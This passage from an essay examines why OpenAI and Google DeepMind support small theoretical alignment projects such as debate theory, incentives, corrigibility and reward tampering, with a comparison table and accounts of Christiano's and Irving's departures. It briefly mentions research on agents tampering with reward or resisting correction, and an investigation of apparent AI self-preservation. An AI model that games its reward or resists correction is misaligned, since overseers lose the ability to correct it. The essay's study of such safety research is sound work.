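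An interest in capability doesn't explain the work on corrigibility and reward tampering, which aims to make an agent accept correction or give up easy reward. The explanation fails most clearly for the watermark, which OpenAI withheld after a survey suggested that it could drive users away. In accounts of its theoretical work, Google DeepMind's safety team doesn't give capability as a reason, so capability's influence is an inference even for the world-model papers.

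### The researcher's reputation

A company might also be paying for a particular person, whose name brings it credibility or whose judgment it trusts.

OpenAI approached Aaronson before he had a project. He was surprised and asked why it wanted a quantum complexity theorist. By his account, the company answered that theoretical computer science was central to alignment. Some people suspected that OpenAI only wanted to be able to say he was working on the problem. Aaronson replied that he couldn't prove otherwise, but that OpenAI's researchers had impressed him by engaging with the questions in detail.

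Most of the other theorists were not famous. Everitt had just finished his doctorate when he wrote the first incentives papers, and many of his co-authors were early in their careers. OpenAI had no say in which researchers received money through The Alignment Project.

Irving kept working on debate theory when he changed employers, and Everitt worked on causal models at DeepMind for years. A company may therefore pursue a line of theory mainly because one employee persists with it, though this is an inference.

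### The cases compared

The table shows how well each explanation fits each case. "Partly" means the explanation covers only some of the papers or only part of the premise. The ratings are judgments based on the accounts above and what is known about who paid.

| Case | Senior sponsor | Low or shared cost | Conferences | Route to a method or test | Capability | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
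| Incentives, DeepMind | yes | yes | yes | partly | no | no |
| Reward tampering, DeepMind | yes | partly | partly | yes | no | partly |
| Corrigibility, DeepMind | unclear | yes | yes | partly | no | no |
| Agency and world models, Google DeepMind | partly | partly | yes | partly | yes | no |
| Debate, OpenAI, 2018 | yes | partly | no | yes | yes | partly |
| Debate theory, Google DeepMind, 2023–2026 | partly | yes | partly | yes | partly | partly |
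| Aaronson, OpenAI | partly | partly | no | partly | no | yes |
| Alignment Project grant, OpenAI | unclear | partly | no | partly | no | no |

Only two explanations, cost and a path from the theory to a method or test, fit every case at least partly. Of these, the researchers themselves regularly mention only the second.

The grant fits these explanations worst, because OpenAI's stated aim was to fund research that might succeed if its own approach failed. UK AISI had a similar motive. The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* says that current safety techniques might all fail at once for the same reasons, and that the institute wanted theory that could give stronger guarantees. Insurance against the failure of other methods is therefore a seventh explanation, but OpenAI's announcement is the only clear example from a company.

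### Two departures

Christiano left OpenAI in January 2021. He told TIME that his biggest reason was wanting to return to theoretical research. His doctorate was in learning theory, but he had spent four years on empirical work, largely because empirical alignment research was undeveloped and he could help start it at OpenAI. He also mentioned that many of his collaborators were leaving to found Anthropic, and that policy benefits from experts who aren't seen as partisans of a company.

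Christiano, a co-author of OpenAI's best-known alignment theorem, thought he should leave to do more theory, though he didn't say that OpenAI had refused to fund it. OpenAI kept the empirical method he had helped develop, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The year after he left, it recruited Aaronson, partly because of the analogies Christiano had championed.

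In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026) and to the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. The appointment puts a theorist in a position to influence the company, but it came seven months after the grant to The Alignment Project, so it can't explain the grant.

Irving left DeepMind in December 2023, mainly because he thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI and governments needed more technical people to help society coordinate. All but one of the people he consulted thought the government job was the better choice. He later told TIME (*Geoffrey Irving*) that even companies that want to put safety ahead of economic pressure cannot easily do so.

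Irving thought at the time that most of the technical research he cared about fitted better inside a company. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026) he calls that "a bad take". He argues that research needing the most advanced models does belong there, but that companies' access to those models, along with culture and some groupthink, keeps their safety work within a fairly narrow range of strategies. He does not complain that DeepMind refused to fund theory.

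Google DeepMind continued its work on debate theory after Irving left. Jonah Brown-Cohen stayed, though most of his co-authors on the later debate papers worked elsewhere. Irving has since started a research organisation, first called Sequent and now Resolution, to pursue several approaches to the safety of superintelligent AI. He also announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, more than 20 times what OpenAI gave The Alignment Project. The grant isn't only for theory, but theorists now have well-funded alternatives to working at a company.

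### Do a few small projects matter?

Companies mostly do empirical alignment research, and these projects are too few and too small to change that. In the comments under a forum copy of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, one of the writers put the team at 30 to 50 people, so a single full-time theorist would be 2% to 3% of it. The post lists three "big bets": overseeing systems that may outperform people, assessing dangerous capabilities, and interpretability. Debate theory belongs to the first, but causal research isn't part of any of them. By 2026 most of the team's work on debate was also empirical.

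So the cases show that a company that mostly runs experiments can still give theory a small amount of support, not that companies value theory as much as experiments. That support still needs an explanation, and the projects' small size is some evidence that cost played a role.

Small projects can also have large effects. The 2018 debate paper led to OpenAI's experiments with people and to debate research at DeepMind and Anthropic. The paper's PSPACE theorem may not fully explain this influence, since other researchers could have adopted the debate game without caring about the theorem.

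### Only the winners are visible

A more serious objection is that we mostly see projects that won support, so the features they share may not be what won it. If a company receives 100 proposals, 80 of them cheap, and chooses ten by a rule that ignores cost, on average eight of the ten will be cheap. The rejected proposals were just as likely to be cheap, but an outsider who sees only the chosen ten might conclude that low cost had helped. The same problem affects the conference explanation, because theorists usually submit their papers to conferences no matter who pays them.

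Projects that companies refused or ended could help show why they backed others. There seems to be no public record of OpenAI or Google DeepMind refusing a theoretical alignment project. The closest example is Google DeepMind's research on grokking, in which a neural network suddenly gets much better at new examples long after it has mastered its training examples. The researchers proposed an explanation and used it to correctly predict several new phenomena. They had hoped that understanding training would improve safety, but Shah and colleagues write that this hope had mostly not worked out. The team stopped investing in the research because other work looked more promising.

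This research wouldn't count as theory-heavy because its main claim relied on experiments, but it is a useful comparison. It had the same executive sponsor as the debate theory and was also a small project with a clear result, but it lacked a continuing route to safer systems. That is evidence for that explanation, though from only one case.

Shah and Farquhar write that their team used to prefer conceptual approaches that it thought could scale to superintelligence, and avoided the immediate priorities of Google's Gemini models. The team now does more work on current models, partly because those models may resemble the ones that speed up AI research, and partly in case advanced AI arrives soon. Theoretical work on debate and agency continued through this change, alongside experiments on both. The results they report include no new theorem on corrigibility, and their work on apparent self-preservation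 was an investigation that traced one case to ambiguous instructions. Corrigibility theory may have lost support because it had no clear test, or the people interested in it may have moved on.

The Alignment Project shows what a record of rejected proposals might look like, though it is a public fund and covers experiments as well as theory. Irving wrote that his team had found about 100 applications very promising but needed another £13–17 million to fund them. OpenAI's contribution would cover 33–43% of that gap. If UK AISI published the 41 shortlisted proposals it didn't fund, with its reasons for rejecting them, outsiders could check whether the funded projects differed from them in any of these six ways.
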